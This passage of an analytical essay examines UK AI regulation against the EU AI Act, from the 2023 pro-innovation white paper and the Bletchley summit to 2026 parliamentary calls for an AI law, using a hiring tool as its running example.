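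Berendt and colleagues go further and call for independent audits of all high-risk systems, both before release and during use. The EU could require the pre-release audits without a new law, because Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other uses where providers now assess themselves. Berendt and colleagues urged the German government to press for this. Two of them work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could gain business from such a rule, although the group also lists academics, journalists and affected communities as possible auditors.

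As evidence, they cite a welfare fraud system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, and Workday's software for screening job applicants, and say that outsiders exposed the harm in both cases. The Workday case is weaker than they make it sound, because the American court had only allowed an age discrimination claim to proceed collectively and had not found that the software discriminated. Neither system had been through a conformity assessment under the Act. The examples show that companies and public bodies can miss or hide problems when they check themselves, but not how often they will do so once they face documentation duties and fines.

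Outside assessment also has problems. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body question whether several procedures borrowed from product safety law suit AI. They argue that this borrowing leads the EU to neglect risks specific to AI when it classifies systems. An assessor with long experience of toys may also know little about testing an AI model.

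The shortage of assessors is still a good reason not to require outside audits for everything at once, but it is a weaker reason to keep self-assessment permanently, since companies have little reason to train assessors for audits that nobody has to buy. The Commission could start by requiring audits for a few uses. Hiring would be a reasonable choice, because rejected applicants can't inspect the tool and may never learn that it made a mistake.

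### Legislation and sector-led regulation

The analysis by Mökander and colleagues shows that a general law adds obligations to a market in assurance. The maker of a hiring tool can decide not to commission an audit in the UK, but in the EU it will have to assess the tool, keep the evidence and show it to the authorities on request. These duties will also apply to British companies that sell there, because the Act covers systems used in the EU wherever the provider is based.

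The EU also needs what CDEI's roadmap was meant to develop, including agreed standards and competent assessors. Mökander and colleagues cited CDEI when they wrote that a suitable auditing ecosystem didn't yet exist. Like the UK's approach, the Act relies partly on sector bodies. Product safety assessors keep their role, and under the proposal financial supervisors would enforce the Act in their own field. Mökander and colleagues also expected voluntary ethics-based audits to continue, for questions that go beyond the law.

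They aimed to improve the draft EU Act and didn't recommend it for the UK. A reader could accept all seven of their points and still prefer to leave British AI to existing regulators.

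## The 2023 white paper and the AI Safety Summit

The white paper that the National AI Strategy had promised came out on 29 March 2023. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge, wrote that the government did not intend to pass new AI laws at first, because legislating too early could burden businesses. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles in their own fields. For the hiring tool from the earlier examples, the principles raise questions like these:

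- **Safety, security and robustness.** Can an applicant trick the tool by hiding instructions in a CV?
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** Do applicants know that software ranks them, and can the employer explain a ranking?
- **Fairness.** Does the tool put women or older applicants at a disadvantage?
- **Accountability and governance.** Who answers for its mistakes, the employer or the developer?
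- **Contestability and redress.** Can a rejected applicant challenge the result?

The department wanted regulators to focus on how people use AI, because the same chatbot poses little risk when it summarises an article but a serious risk when it gives medical advice.

The principles had no legal force. Later, when Parliament had time, the department expected to introduce a legal duty for regulators to have "due regard" to them. Regulators would then have to weigh the principles when making decisions, but could still conclude that something else mattered more. The duty would not bind companies. The department said it would drop the idea if regulators applied the principles well without it.

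Central functions inside government would monitor whether the framework worked, track risks across the economy and look for gaps between regulators. Businesses and civil society groups had asked for more of this central support than ministers first planned. There would be no new AI regulator. Assurance and technical standards would supplement the framework, as in the 2021 roadmap.

### PwC's briefing

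PwC summarised the white paper for financial services clients the next month in a short briefing, *Government sets out approach to regulating AI* (2023). The briefing has no named author, but Axente, then a senior manager, is one of its five contacts.

PwC mostly described the policy without judging it. It covered the principles, the expected duty on regulators and the central functions, and explained that the government wanted technical standards in three layers. The first would apply in every sector and give companies a common foundation. The second would deal with particular problems such as bias, for example in credit scoring or HR. The third would help companies comply with the rules of a specific sector. A maker of hiring software might follow a general standard on managing AI risk, another on measuring bias and a third for recruitment.

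PwC told firms to review their governance against the five principles, and to assign staff and set up procedures for dealing with regulators. It also advised them to watch regulators outside their own sector and new laws in the EU, the US and China. It recommended data and ethics frameworks, including "responsible AI toolkits", and linked to its own web page on responsible AI. Axente had co-written PwC's toolkit, so the briefing promoted her work as well as explaining the policy. The briefing named her as a contact, but this isn't evidence that she endorsed the policy, because a consultancy has to tell clients what the government plans whatever its staff think.

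### For and against sector-led regulation

The parliamentary group that Axente advised took evidence on the white paper on 13 June 2023, but she was not one of the speakers and PwC did not take part. Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023), the group's account of the session, lists six speakers, who came from techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI company Satalia and two of PwC's competitors, Deloitte and Accenture.

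The speakers agreed that the five principles were the right ones. Antony Walker of techUK supported dividing the work among regulators, but wanted the government to fund them and move quickly. Sulabh Soral of Deloitte also backed the approach and thought it needed strong regulators. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute objected that the government had treated the principles as alike, when some have a clear basis in law and others have no legal remedy behind them. He also wanted the government to distinguish between large technology companies and the small firms that depend on them. People surveyed before the session were split almost evenly on whether the white paper struck the right balance, but the percentages are consistent with only 28 respondents.

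The main argument for sector-led regulation is that regulators know their own fields. The medicines regulator already knows how to judge evidence that a diagnostic product works, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, thought that relying on existing regulators could lead to new forms of governance suited to each context. The other advantage is flexibility, since a regulator can revise guidance faster than Parliament can amend an Act. The EU's experience partly supports this, because the EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI before they began.

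Roberts and colleagues still doubted that the government would make the approach work. They argued that central government increasingly wanted to promote innovation by weakening checks, which would undermine the regulators' efforts. They also thought the UK might end up reluctantly following other jurisdictions, especially the EU. Axente did not co-write this paper, but Luciano Floridi, one of her co-authors on the EU paper, did.

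The approach also leaves gaps between regulators, as the government had admitted in 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, complained in 2024 that the government proposed nothing to close these gaps, so nobody would be accountable for AI's effects there. The institute's Michael Birtwistle gave hiring as an example to a later parliamentary inquiry, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, but neither supervises recruiters the way financial regulators supervise banks.

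Regulators' limited powers are another weakness. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that British law applies to AI mainly once somebody is using it, and that regulators can't test a system before release or block a dangerous one. The committee added in its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to their customers. An employer could therefore be responsible for a biased hiring tool it can't inspect or repair.

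Coordination is difficult too. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and none deals only with AI. Regulators told the committee that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that legal powers alone would not be enough. This counts against the current arrangement, but it also suggests that a new law would not fix the problems by itself.

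General-purpose models make all three problems worse. If a bank, a hospital and an employer build on the same model, each regulator examines one use and nobody examines the model. In 2024 the government admitted that existing laws and regulators' remits might not deal with the risks of highly capable general-purpose systems, as one expert noted in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions. Sector regulators could keep their role while another body oversaw the models and the gaps. The objections are therefore stronger against relying only on existing regulators than against using them at all.

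### The summit at Bletchley Park

By late 2023 the government was paying more attention to these models. It hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). The summit's objectives included a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and possible collaboration on safety research, according to techUK's *AI safety*.

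On the first day, 28 countries, including the US, China and India, joined the EU in issuing the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reports that they named cyber security, biotechnology and disinformation as the main areas of risk and agreed to support a network of scientific research. The declaration is not a treaty, and it neither requires companies to test models nor gives governments the power to stop one.

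Critics thought the summit neglected the harm AI was already doing. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter beforehand that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked in a London speech that week whether a faulty algorithm that costs an older man his health cover isn't "existential for him". Peta Masters, a researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that the leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticised the lack of steps towards regulation.

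Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, answered that the alternative to the summit was no event at all. That is a fair defence of the diplomacy. China was unlikely to send a delegation to discuss British recruitment software, and a narrow agenda probably made it easier for so many governments to sign. The complaint is stronger against the government's domestic policy, because the principles meant to protect job applicants still had no legal force.

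Some of the dangers discussed at Bletchley are now causing harm. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). But testing frontier models for catastrophic risks would do little about two other harms that the human rights committee heard about: sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and software that profiles prisoners and disproportionately affects those from ethnic minorities.

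The summit's most lasting result is probably the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Burnham, who leads the Labour Party, credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with setting it up and called it a "global asset".

IAPP lists Axente as a speaker at its 2025 UK data protection conference, in a session called "The Bletchley Declaration: Current Best Practices for AI Safety". No account of what she said there has been found, and the title doesn't show whether she thought the declaration was adequate.

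### The wait for a law

The government replied to comments on the white paper on 6 February 2024, a few months later than planned. It kept its approach (Haynes Boone, *Publication of UK Government's response to 2023 White Paper on AI regulation*, 2024) and required key regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April (Wilkins, *Government announces initiatives to assist regulation of AI*, 2024). It also accepted that AI would need legislation once people understood the risks better.

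The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, broadly supported this step-by-step approach but wanted faster progress. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that waiting for further conditions to be met before legislating risked being "too little, too late". One of the Science Media Centre's experts predicted that legal duties on AI providers were a couple of years away, but they did not arrive that soon.

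Labour won the July 2024 election and promised a law on the developers of the most powerful models in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. A witness told Parliament's human rights inquiry in October 2025 that ministers had reportedly delayed the consultation on it, and that they expected it to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". The 2026 speech contained a Regulating for Growth Bill but no AI bill, according to *AI*, a page by the charity Glitch. ERP Today's account of Axente's 2024 talk advised companies to start before broader regulation arrived, and that regulation has still not arrived.

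In September 2026, the human rights committee called for a much wider law. It wanted Parliament to ban some uses of AI, require approval before release for others that pose a high risk to human rights, and put lighter duties on the rest. A new independent regulator would write codes of practice, take complaints and punish companies that broke the rules. This would bring the UK closer to the EU's approach, although the EU mostly lets providers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

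In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI, the most advanced models. It identified ten gaps. For example, the government has no legal right to examine models, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and developers don't have to report incidents. The committee thought the UK could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, but it didn't expect a voluntary market to fill these gaps.

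Ministers have given mixed signals about legislating on AI. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement, because a developer who trains on material without permission could be sued but is unlikely to commit a crime. On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". That month, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government also proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test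 their systems.

On 30 November Burnham set out a plan for the G20, a group of major economies that the UK will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He aims to reach the agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and has set no timetable for a British AI bill.

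Business Quarter also reports that the government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November and stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators. Campaigners seem to have missed the reply, because Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, complained that there hadn't been one.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended sector-based oversight and rejected compulsory independent testing of frontier models before release. He argued that no country could pass such a law alone and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business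 committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds has a point about bargaining power, because the UK is a smaller market than the EU and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. But the EU already imposes duties on general-purpose models, and the big American companies still sell there. Under his position, Burnham's third guardrail would also depend on developers' consent until other countries agree to make checks compulsory.

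His argument is much weaker against the human rights committee's other proposals, which also cover how British organisations use AI. A law requiring employers to tell applicants when software ranks them, and to let them challenge the result, would put the burden on employers, so an American developer would have little reason to withdraw a model because of it.
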